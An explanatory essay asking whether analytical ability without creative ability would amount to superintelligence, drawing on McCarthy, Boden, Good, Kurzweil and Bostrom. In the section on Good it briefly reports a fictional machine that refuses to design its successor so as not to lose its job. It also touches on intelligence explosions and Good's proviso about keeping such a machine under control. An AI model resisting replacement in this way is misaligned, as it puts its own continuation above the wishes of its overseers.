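# Would analytical capability alone amount to superintelligence?

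## The question and its terms

Superintelligence usually means an intellect far above human level across nearly all intellectual domains. The word appears to cover two different abilities. One is working things out, which includes deducing, calculating, weighing evidence and choosing the best of several options. The other is coming up with things, such as a theory or a new sort of engine. People who do intellectual work for a living mostly do some of each, which makes it easy to assume that a machine would too.

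The question is whether a machine with only analytical capability would be a superintelligence. Such a machine, here called the *pure analyst*, could judge whether a proof is valid, or which of four turbine designs will fail soonest, better than all human experts. But it would never propose a concept it had not been given, raise a problem of its own or sketch a new kind of design.

Before anyone can answer the question, it must be clear whether the machine never proposes anything new because it can't, or merely because nobody has asked it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in people. Some philosophers treat creativity as an ability, while others treat it as a disposition, meaning an ability that its owner tends to use when given the chance. The pure analyst lacks the ability itself, so no instruction or reward would get it to produce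 a new concept. A machine that could invent things but didn't would be a different case, and probably an easier one.

### Three questions in one

Whether the pure analyst is a superintelligence depends partly on what "superintelligence" means. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, informally describes it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans. The pure analyst would out-reason any university, but universities also employ people who found new fields, and the description doesn't specify whether a machine must match them at founding fields to count as more capable overall. Picking a definition would end the dispute, but some definitions capture what people care about better than others.

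A factual question underlies the verbal one: can analytical ability exist without creative ability? The thought experiment assumes that it can. But perhaps anything good enough at judging ideas can already produce them, in which case nobody could build a purely analytical system and it would hardly matter what to call it.

Much of the interest in superintelligence comes from the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about this prospect in 1965, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later devoted two books to the Singularity, his name for a future period of technological change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. No definition will settle whether analysis alone could set off an intelligence explosion or whether some invention is also needed.

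Whether a purely analytical system counts as superintelligent is also a separate question from whether it would start an intelligence explosion. Someone could deny that it is superintelligent and still expect it to start one, or call it superintelligent and expect it to do nothing but answer people's questions indefinitely.

### Two readings of analytical capability

"Analytical capability" has a narrow and a wide reading. On the *narrow reading*, it means deriving, calculating, checking, and choosing among problems and options that someone else has supplied. The *wide reading* adds searching for solutions within a space of possibilities that someone else has specified.

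The computer scientist John McCarthy returned over several decades to a puzzle that illustrates the difference. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. They can't, and the usual proof is short. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

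*Checking* a proof of the mutilated chess board result is analysis on the narrow reading. In *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board*, Paulson verified the result with Isabelle, a program that tests the steps of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Paulson chose the formalisation's level of abstraction himself, and he concluded that a good formalisation has to be at the right level.

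*Searching* for a proof inside a formal system that someone else has laid down counts as analytical only on the wide reading. McCarthy's *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999) describes a program by Mark Stickel that did this. The program works on 256 yes-or-no statements, one for each of the 64 squares and each of four directions, saying that a domino sticks out of that square in that direction. Formulas require that a domino stick out of each usable square in exactly one direction, that the square it enters have a domino pointing back, and that no domino hang over the edge or onto a missing corner. The program took about five seconds on a desktop processor of the late 1990s to establish that no combination of answers satisfies all the formulas. It made no use of the squares' colours, and McCarthy called proofs of this type "genuinely non-creative".

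*Inventing* the idea of using the colours falls outside both readings. McCarthy proposed to call a solution creative if it involves concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. To show how absent colour is, he wrote the puzzle out in elementary logic. The resulting language can number the rows and columns and record which neighbouring squares share a domino, but it has no means of mentioning a square's colour, or even of counting squares of a certain sort. In set theory, which is richer, the missing concept fits on one line:

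colour(*x*, *y*) = the remainder when *x* + *y* is divided by 2

McCarthy counted this definition as a creative step, though it doesn't solve the puzzle by itself. The key step is noticing that every domino covers one square of each colour. Once told this, the pure analyst can finish the proof, even on the narrow reading.

The colouring argument matters even if search reaches the same answer, partly because it takes less work. In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for proof programs. For resolution, one standard method, he was right in a strong sense, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. The colouring argument covers larger boards with no extra effort. Resolution can also produce short proofs if it may introduce additional variables, which comes close to letting the program define its own terms.

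Still, an analyst on the wide reading can settle questions by searching that mathematicians had failed to settle. *The Science of Brute Force*, by Heule and Kullmann, describes a 200-terabyte proof that solved a long-standing open problem about splitting the whole numbers into two groups. A computer built the proof entirely automatically.

What counts as "inventing a concept" is also less clear than the colouring example suggests. McCarthy's lectures on the puzzle set off an informal competition for the *least* creative proof, and Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that never mentions colour. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying within it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend into the second row. The same reasoning gives an odd number extending from each row to the next. There are seven of these odd numbers, so the total of vertical dominoes is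 odd. By the same argument sideways, the total of horizontal dominoes is also odd. Two odd totals add up to an even number, but covering the board would take 31 dominoes, so it can't be done. McCarthy decided that this proof was surely creative after all. He also conceded that one could call the colours implicit from the start, since chessboards come coloured. Whether a machine has invented a concept therefore depends on which concepts it began with, and these would be hard to list for a machine that had absorbed a large library.

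### Creative ability

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, on which a product is creative if it is both new and valuable. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, call these conditions "originality" and "effectiveness" and say they are widely accepted. The value condition excludes nonsense such as a random string of letters, which may be entirely new. *Creative ability* is therefore the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable.

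Some philosophers dispute this definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that a creative thing need not be valuable. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once, and so fails even at torture, but they would still call it creative. Other philosophers keep the value condition and add requirements about how the thing came to be, for instance that an agent made it. Such a requirement could disqualify a machine whatever it produced, so it matters which definition people are using when they deny that computers create.

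The best-known addition is surprise. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, requires it alongside novelty and value in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), whether the product is an idea or a physical object. Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Creativity in AI*, adopt her version and compare it to the United States Patent Office's requirement that inventions be new, useful and non-obvious.

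Boden distinguishes *psychological* creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from *historical* creativity, where as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first. Whatever is new to history is also new to its maker, so psychological creativity is the more basic notion, and a pure analyst must lack it. A machine that reinvented calculus unaided would therefore not be a pure analyst, even though it would add nothing to mathematics. Historical novelty presumably matters more for an intelligence explosion, which requires machines better than the existing ones.

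Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. The other two involve a *conceptual space*, which is the set of possibilities that a given stock of concepts and rules allows, such as all the legal moves in a game or all the sonnets anyone could write. *Exploratory* creativity finds something new within the space, while *transformational* creativity changes the space itself. Boden illustrates transformational creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) with the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the old rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms with open ends, benzene couldn't be a ring. Kekulé dropped the requirement that the ends be open, which led to a branch of chemistry that nobody could have reached by following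 the old rule.

Ismayilzada and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who distinguishes finding a chess move unlike any known move from inventing chess itself. In Boden's terms, finding the move is exploratory creativity and inventing the game is transformational creativity.

The border between exploring and transforming isn't sharp. Even a trivial change to the rules permits something the old rules forbade, and Boden suggests counting superficial tweaks as exploration. She also mentions Geraint Wiggins's objection that transformation is only exploration one level up, a search through possible sets of rules. She replies that transforming alters some of the initial rules of the space, while exploring leaves them alone. If a person has listed the permissible rule changes, a pure analyst can look through them by ordinary search, but it can't draw up the list itself.

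Exploratory creativity overlaps almost completely with the wide reading of analytical capability. A machine that searches the legal moves of chess and finds a strong one that no player had thought of has produced something new, valuable and surprising. That counts as analysis on the wide reading and as creativity on Boden's scheme. So two people who disagree about whether a pure analyst could be creative may still agree about everything the machine would do. Boden holds that the vast majority of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time that way.

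Combinational creativity is partly analytical. A computer can easily put two stored ideas together, as Boden points out, but the hard part is telling which combinations are worth keeping. If someone supplies both the ideas and a test of value, a machine can find the valuable combinations by searching. Harvey had no such test, and his comparison arguably gave people a new concept of the heart. On the wide reading, a pure analyst would therefore lack transformational creativity and the part of combinational creativity that yields new concepts. On the narrow reading, it would also lack exploratory creativity.

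### Design ability

*Design ability* is the ability to devise an artefact, method or machine that meets a purpose. Designing is easy to confuse with creating, partly because the same people are often good at both. An engineer who adapts a known type of bridge to a new river has to work out the span, the foundations and the loads, and may need years of training to do it safely. The exact measurements are new, but the design involves little creation, because another competent engineer would have drawn up much the same plan. In *Creativity*, Lubart and Thornhill-Miller distinguish routine thinking from original thinking. Adapting the bridge draws mostly on routine thinking, while coming up with the idea of hanging a roadway from cables took original thinking.

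Creation without design happens too. Harvey built nothing when he called the heart a pump.

Patent law roughly separates routine design from creative design by requiring that an invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the art. Boden cites a program from the early 1980s that met this test, since its design for a three-dimensional silicon chip earned a patent. On the wide reading, the pure analyst could do plenty of routine design, such as adapting an existing kind of bridge, if someone had specified which dimensions and materials it may vary. It could not come up with a new kind of bridge. An intelligence explosion consists of machines designing machines, so how far a pure analyst could carry one depends largely on how much routine design can improve machines.

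### Four views

On one view, superintelligence includes creative ability by definition, so a pure analyst does not qualify however well it reasons. Moruzzi (2020), in *Artificial Creativity and General Intelligence*, defends the related claim that creativity is a crucial component of general intelligence. A rival view holds that creating is a kind of searching and judging, so a strong enough analyst would also be a creator. Others think that creating needs something that no amount of analysis can supply. Some reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. On their view, a machine could be far above people in one respect and below them in another, with no further fact about which is more intelligent.

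## What Good and Kurzweil argued

Good and Kurzweil both argued that a machine must be able to design machines before it can start improving them. Neither asked whether a purely analytical machine would be superintelligent, and they said less about where new ideas come from.

### Good's argument in steps

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), wrote mostly about memory, meaning and the brain. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes up two sentences near the start. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

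1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines far better than any person can.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, until machines had left human intelligence far behind.

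Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 needs another premise, because a machine could be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. If people designed the first machine, though, a better designer than they are should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later wrote a version of the argument that states such premises explicitly.

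Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at *all* intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he never had to argue separately that a very intelligent machine would be able to design things, and he didn't. A machine that couldn't design would not be ultraintelligent, however well it did everything else.

The pure analyst is such a machine, because it can't devise anything of a new kind. It therefore doesn't meet the definition in step 1, so the later steps don't apply to it. Good's argument doesn't rule out that a pure analyst could start an intelligence explosion, but anyone who thinks analysis would be enough needs a different argument.

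The wide reading of analytical capability helps only a little here, because it allows the pure analyst only some routine design. Step 3 requires a machine that surpasses the cleverest human designers, some of whom invent new kinds of machines.

Good's definition also requires a machine to surpass humans in "all" intellectual activities, though only design matters for the explosion. A machine that out-designs every engineer but can't write a decent sonnet or follow a joke isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense, yet steps 4 and 5 apply to it just as well.

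Good didn't say whether the designing would be routine or creative, though he seems to have expected both. He wrote that building the first machine would involve choosing the right parameters, which sounds like a search through known options, and choosing the "design philosophy", which doesn't. He thought designers would arrive at a design by successive approximation, using speculation as well as theory and experiment, especially at the beginning. When he wrote of later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", he was crediting them with devising new principles, which the pure analyst can't do.

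Good described one way for a machine to improve that takes less invention. In a science-fiction story he mentions, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. A machine with only analytical capability could presumably do this as well, by ordering more processors. But Good was only explaining how to get around a machine's reluctance, and he didn't say how far a machine would improve if it had no new ideas about how to use the equipment.

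### Good on imagination

Good expected that people and computers working closely together might do the best intellectual work until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. The computer would be faster and more accurate at routine calculation, and the person would be more imaginative. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had told him in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". People would work with a pure analyst in roughly this way, supplying the ideas and leaving it to work out the consequences.

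Good thought much of imagination in chess comes down to routine. Many ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine with the master's routines might look imaginative to onlookers and even to its programmer. He believed much the same was true of other kinds of thinking.

The chess example shows that people may call a move imaginative only because they don't know the routine behind it, but not that all imagination is routine. Somebody had to find each idea before masters could learn it, and Good claimed only that a large part of imagination can be reduced to routine. He also cared about the difference between thinking and looking things up. He wrote that a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would win a "hollow victory", and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row to make memorised openings useless.

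Good also thought it "very possible" that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or on something closer to natural language than to formal logic. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had argued that a computer could take instructions in ordinary language only after a deep analysis of meaning, which involves "the logic of analogy". The programming languages of the time barely handled that logic. Together the two passages suggest that scientists get ideas partly by analogy and that language carries the analogies. If so, a machine that worked only in formal logic would lack an ingredient of scientific imagination, but engineers might be able to add it.

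The 1962 essay also contains an earlier version of the intelligence explosion. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. Spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before.

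Good treated Newton's genius as a slightly larger amount of what every baby has. If that is right, a machine far enough beyond ordinary people in intelligence would also have Newton's originality, so nobody would build a pure analyst by accident. But Good asserted this assumption without arguing for it. He mentioned in a note that a brain with too many neurons might have insuperable problems of organisation, though he thought there were better explanations for why people aren't cleverer.

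Good also considered that he might be wrong about machines, and that people might have to settle for ones that are "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needs a huge memory and only a little intelligence. These machines would transform scientific research and trading. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. If machines could go no further than this, Good thought the main hope of an explosion in the sciences and arts would lie in specially bred men and women. But he considered it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that machines could go further.

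This is the closest Good came to discussing a machine without creative ability, and he evidently didn't expect it to set off an intelligence explosion. But the machine under the ceiling, with its vast memory and modest intelligence, is much weaker than the pure analyst, which can out-reason everyone alive. Good could consistently have expected the first to change how scientists work without setting off an explosion, and the second to set one off. An editor of the volume added that human scientists might keep an advantage over even a very good machine because they could take clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

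### Kurzweil's Singularity

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), opens a section by quoting Good's argument but leaves out the proviso about docility that comes next. His own argument starts from a historical trend he calls the *law of accelerating returns*. He argues that technological progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to make the next. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he states the law for information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

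In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the rate at which people change their fundamental technical approaches was doubling every decade, while the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He calculated from the first figure that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

The trend looks smooth on a graph, but it has depended on some abrupt inventions. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by Edge, Kurzweil describes how computers passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. The transistor, which took over, was a different approach. A pure analyst on the wide reading could have done the shrinking, but it couldn't have come up with the transistor unless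 someone had already described a range of possible devices that included it. Kurzweil is therefore extrapolating a trend that people have sustained partly by creative design, and something has to keep supplying that creativity for the trend to continue.

Kurzweil expects that once machines can "design and engineer technology as humans do", only much faster, they will have access to their own designs and be able to change them, and each improvement will speed up the next. Good had included this ability to design in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, while Kurzweil makes it a condition for self-improvement. Designing "as humans do" presumably includes inventing new kinds of machine, since humans sometimes do that. So a machine that can only analyze, which doesn't count as ultraintelligent for Good, doesn't meet Kurzweil's condition either.

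Kurzweil illustrates the effect by imagining 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and their inventions would include technology to make themselves even more intelligent. At a million times today's speed, they would make a century of progress in an hour. But these scientists can already form new concepts, and a machine that lacks this ability won't gain it by running a thousand times faster.

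Kurzweil also quotes a 1993 essay on the technological singularity by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. Vinge argued that humans outpaced natural selection by trying out possibilities in their heads, and that machines that could do this much faster would create even more intelligent successors in less and less time.

Kurzweil and Good differ most clearly on what will happen to people. Good thought machines would leave human intelligence far behind, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with them. In 2005 he described tiny robots that would enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside its neurons. In 2024 he wrote that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most higher-order thinking, to computers in the cloud. He expects AI will then be an extension of people rather than a competitor. He thinks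 those who decline will still fall behind, and in the 2005 book he says the machines will appear to them as "devoted servants".

Kurzweil has not always given the merger of people with AI the same role in the Singularity. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he calls the merger "just the precursor" and says that the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so fast that unenhanced people can't follow. In 2024, he described people merging with AI and expanding their minds, then wrote, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." A Cato Institute review of the 2024 book, however, puts self-redesign at the core of his definition. The difference matters here because a cycle of redesign needs machines that can design, but a merger might not.

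If somebody connected a purely analytical machine to a human brain, the person could supply concepts and problems and the machine could work through them very quickly. The pair would be creative even though the machine was not. Kurzweil doesn't rely on this possibility. He expects information technology to take in *all* human knowledge and proficiency, and the artificial parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts. If only the biological part could have new ideas, it might slow down the rest.

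### Kurzweil on creativity

Kurzweil writes mostly about how much creativity there will be, and the passages cited here do not explain what creativity is. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would "vastly amplify human creativity", and he complained that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes a similar passage from his 2024 book, in which he predicts that people will extend the neocortex into the cloud and so enhance their abilities, including producing and appreciating creative works.

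Kurzweil's explanation comes from his theory of the brain. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Big Think's *What's the Big Idea?* quotes him calling it "a metaphor machine" and adding, "That's why humans are creative." The website Prometheus Root quotes a line from the book in which he defines finding a metaphor as "recognizing a pattern despite differences in detail and context". Since he attributes creativity to finding metaphors, and defines that as recognising patterns, he seems to treat creativity, or at least a central part of it, as pattern recognition.

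William Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump fits this account well, because the two have little in common on the surface but both push fluid through pipes. The account explains less well why the comparison was useful. A heart also resembles a clenched fist, but that resemblance taught people little about physiology. Kurzweil says in the same passage that people find metaphors "trivially every moment of our lives", which makes it harder to see why so few people have ideas like Harvey's. He could answer that the rarer metaphors depend on more abstract patterns, which would fit his claim that adding layers to the neocortex will allow far more abstract thought. But he would still need to explain how a mind tells useful patterns from useless ones.

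In the Edge talk, Kurzweil calls pattern recognition "the fundamental capability of the human brain" and says that people rely on it because they can't think fast enough to analyse situations logically. He also addresses the worry that engineers will have fast hardware without knowing the brain's methods, in which case "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He replies that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially, and doesn't suggest that the calculator would be good enough.

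The 2024 book similarly contrasts two ways of building AI. In the *symbolic* approach, programmers write down rules and the machine applies them. Kurzweil's example is the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that combined axioms step by step to reach a proof. With ten axioms to choose from at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. Kurzweil writes that human mathematicians ultimately do the same thing, except that a machine can in theory try every combination. This makes mathematics sound like pure search, and it leaves out the mutilated chessboard, where the short proof came from a concept the axioms don't mention.

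But Kurzweil also thinks that the symbolic approach runs into a "complexity ceiling". A set of *n* rules has 2^*n* − 1 combinations that might go wrong, which is 31 for five rules, 1,023 for ten and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Even if very few combinations cause trouble, eventually a new rule that fixes one mistake is likely to introduce several others. In the rival *connectionist* approach, a network of simple units learns from examples and can find patterns that would never have occurred to its programmers.

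On Kurzweil's account, a machine gets past the ceiling by finding patterns that nobody gave it, which is more than analysis on the narrow reading. It is harder to say whether this is also more than analysis on the wide reading. People choose the network's structure, its examples and the measure of success, and training then searches for connection strengths that score well. Those who think creating is a kind of searching and judging would describe all of this as search within a specified space.

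Kurzweil had tried the idea as a teenager, a few years after Good's remark about uninspired machine music. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* describes a program of his that found patterns in music and used them to write original pieces. According to The New Republic, these were in the style of dead classical composers. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, since the program produced new pieces within a style it had learned. This example gives no reason to think the same method would lead to a new style.

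Kurzweil also makes a point similar to Good's about chess. He says people regard a task as difficult and uniquely human until a machine does it, and then they think less of it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of an image was one of the most intellectually challenging things for a machine, and that he thought it would take at least two more decades to achieve. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to true intelligence. People may move the standard to suit themselves, but they may also have been wrong about what the task required, as Good's amateurs were about chess.

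### The two accounts side by side

| | Good | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | Machines that design better machines | Accelerating technological progress, which machines eventually take over by redesigning themselves |
| What ability it needs | Machine design, included under "all" intellectual activities | The ability to design and engineer technology as humans do |
| What happens to people | Machines leave human intelligence far behind | People merge with machines; those who decline can't keep up |
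| What creativity is | No full theory; much of imagination is routine, and scientific imagination may need language | Largely pattern recognition, including the recognition of metaphors |

### The forecasts so far

In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but it did not happen then. He may already have doubted that date when he wrote his 1965 paper, in which he expected that the achievements of people working with computers by 1980 would attract large grants for further development. This implies that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive after 1980. He was also sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the period, ran at about 80 million.

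Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. He predicted to within about a year when a computer would beat a human chess champion, and he was fairly accurate about supercomputers. In 2005 he expected them to reach 10^16 calculations per second around the end of the decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. He also expected that much computing power to cost about $1,000 by 2020. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2020 performed tens of trillions of standard calculations per second, several hundred times fewer than he expected. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use.

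Kurzweil's own later figures also show a slower trend than he had claimed. If the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every year from 2005, it would have grown about 260,000-fold by 2023. He puts the actual growth at about 11,200-fold after inflation, which is a doubling every sixteen months. That is still exponential growth, but the total is less than a twentieth of what yearly doubling would have produced.

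Kurzweil's predictions about biology were further off. He wrote in 2005 that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He also called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Neither has happened. The second failure is relevant to creativity because he expected engineers to work out how the brain recognises patterns before giving machines the same talent. They have since built powerful pattern recognisers by training large neural networks, without even a nearly complete model of the brain. His mistake about the method doesn't show that he was wrong about what machines will eventually be able to do.

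The dates of Kurzweil's two best-known predictions are still to come. He has said since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than those of other versions. By his account, a machine that passes has mastered language and common sense as humans possess them. Passing would not show that it can devise a new kind of machine. He puts the Singularity at 2045 in both books. Anyone checking that forecast will have to decide whether to look for machines that redesign themselves too fast for unenhanced people to follow, or for people who have merged with machines.

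## The view that superintelligence includes creative ability by definition

Good's definition of superintelligence covers every intellectual activity, so it excludes a system with only analytical ability. Several later writers have defined superintelligence almost as broadly, and on this view their definitions exclude such a system too.

### The case for the view

The argument's premises are that a superintelligence is a general intelligence far above human level and that general intelligence includes the ability to invent. If both are true, a mind that can't invent lacks part of general intelligence, so it can't be a superintelligence.

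The premise about superintelligence fits the way most people use the word. Erler and Müller (2025) observe in *AI as IA* that people typically explain superintelligence in terms of general human intelligence, with "super" meaning more of the same. That would presumably include more inventiveness.

Moruzzi supports the premise about general intelligence, and so does Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom wrote that by "intelligence" he meant creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as "book-smarts".

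Another reason to include invention, apart from how people use the word, is that general intelligence is supposed to work on unfamiliar problems, and existing concepts may not be enough to solve them. A perfect reasoner in 1350 with every medical book then written could have ranked their explanations of plague, such as bad air and the positions of the planets, but to work out the role of bacteria it would have had to form an idea that the books didn't contain.

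Nearly everyone is creative in Boden's psychological sense, which requires only that an idea be new to the person who has it. A child who makes up a game is creative in this sense, but the pure analyst isn't. So although most people have general intelligence without ever having an idea that is new to history, this doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without creativity.

The argument is weaker where it moves from having an ability to excelling at it. Perhaps a general intelligence must be able to invent, but it could be superior overall without being superior at inventing, just as people call a physicist brilliant even if she has no social skills. This objection supports counting a machine as superintelligent if it reasoned far better than anyone and invented about as well as an average person, but not if it could only analyze and couldn't invent concepts at all.

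### A machine with ten abilities

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how they let strengths offset weaknesses. Suppose intellectual work draws on ten abilities, and a human expert scores 1 on each. An analytical system scores 20 on eight of them, such as deduction, calculation and checking, but 0.5 on the two creative ones, forming new concepts and devising new kinds of design.

The 0.5 is generous. Strictly, the pure analyst should get 0 for forming new concepts, but on the wide reading of analytical capability it can do the part of creative work that consists of exploring a known space. Its scores can be summarised in at least three ways:

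- average: (8 × 20 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 16.1
- minimum: 0.5
- share of abilities above human level: 8 / 10 = 80%

The analyst is about 16 times as good as an expert by the average score, but half as good by the minimum. Changing the two creative scores to 0 would barely lower the average, to 16.

The right summary depends on how the abilities work together. In a decathlon, points from each event add up, so an athlete can do badly at one event and still win, but a triathlete who can't swim never reaches the cycling stage. Research is a bit like both, because a mathematician can make up for a lack of original ideas by working on other people's problems, but somebody has to have the ideas.

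The same scores give a more modest result if they measure speed and the work has to happen in stages. A project might take human experts ten months, with one month for each ability. The analyst would need 8/20 = 0.4 months for the eight analytical stages and 2/0.5 = 4 months for the two creative ones, for a total of 4.4 months. It would finish only about 2.3 times as fast as the experts, and it would never finish if its creative scores were 0.

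### The definitions applied

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far ahead of the cleverest people in "practically every field", and he listed social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity among the fields. "Practically every" allows some exceptions, but Bostrom would hardly have named scientific creativity if a machine could qualify without it. A machine with only analytical capability would therefore not meet his definition.

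Bostrom applied the definition strictly elsewhere too. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but aren't superintelligences, partly because they aren't intellects and partly because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By the same reasoning, a purely analytical system's weakness at invention should count against it.

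By 2014 Bostrom had dropped the list of fields. In his book that year, he tentatively defined a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller). If each of the ten abilities is a domain, the analyst exceeds humans in eight, which few people would call "virtually all".

But "domains" could mean subjects, such as medicine, law and physics, in which case creative work is part of every domain. Suppose each subject uses all ten abilities equally. If the score in a subject is the average of those abilities, the analyst scores 16.1 in every subject and could pass them all. If the score is limited by the worst ability, the analyst scores 0.5 in every subject and fails them all. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which calculation to use. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues more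 broadly that Bostrom's book hardly discusses what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it.

Bostrom also allowed for *domain-specific* superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one area and are no use outside it. Erler and Müller give the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. The analyst fits this category badly because it can reason about any subject. The moral adviser that some philosophers have proposed is a closer match. It would work out what a person's stated values imply, and because the person supplies those values, this work is analysis even on the narrow reading. Erler and Müller think that such an adviser could be superhuman at moral reasoning without being a general intelligence.

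Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both computer scientists, proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007. It gives an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has seen so far.
- Υ(*π*), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence score.
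- *E* is the set of all computable environments. An environment is a task or world that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards, which can add up to at most 1.
- *μ* is one of these environments.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate it.
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
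- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments.

The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits gets about a millionth. The score is therefore a kind of weighted average, and it has no threshold. Genewein and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they can treat intelligence as a continuum without fixing exactly where superintelligence begins.

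Averaging favors the analyst. If creative tasks carried a share *w* of the total weight, the analyst's average in the example would be 20 − 19.5*w*, which stays above the human expert's 1 unless *w* is more than about 97%. The formula limits rewards, however, so the lead would be smaller. If an expert earned 0.5 in each of ten equally weighted environments, the analyst could earn at most 1 in each of eight of them, not twenty times the expert's reward. With 0.25 in each of the other two, it would average at most 0.85, or 1.7 times the expert's score.

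The weights don't necessarily favour the analyst either. *K*(*μ*) measures the length of a task's description, not the difficulty of solving it, and McCarthy's chessboard puzzle takes only a few lines to describe. The formula also assumes that nobody tells the agent the rules of its environment, so an agent that could consider only the rules somebody had listed for it might do badly in many environments that don't seem to require creativity. (AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score.) The measure probably places the analyst above humans, but this depends on how much the analyst's trouble with new concepts also impairs its ordinary learning.

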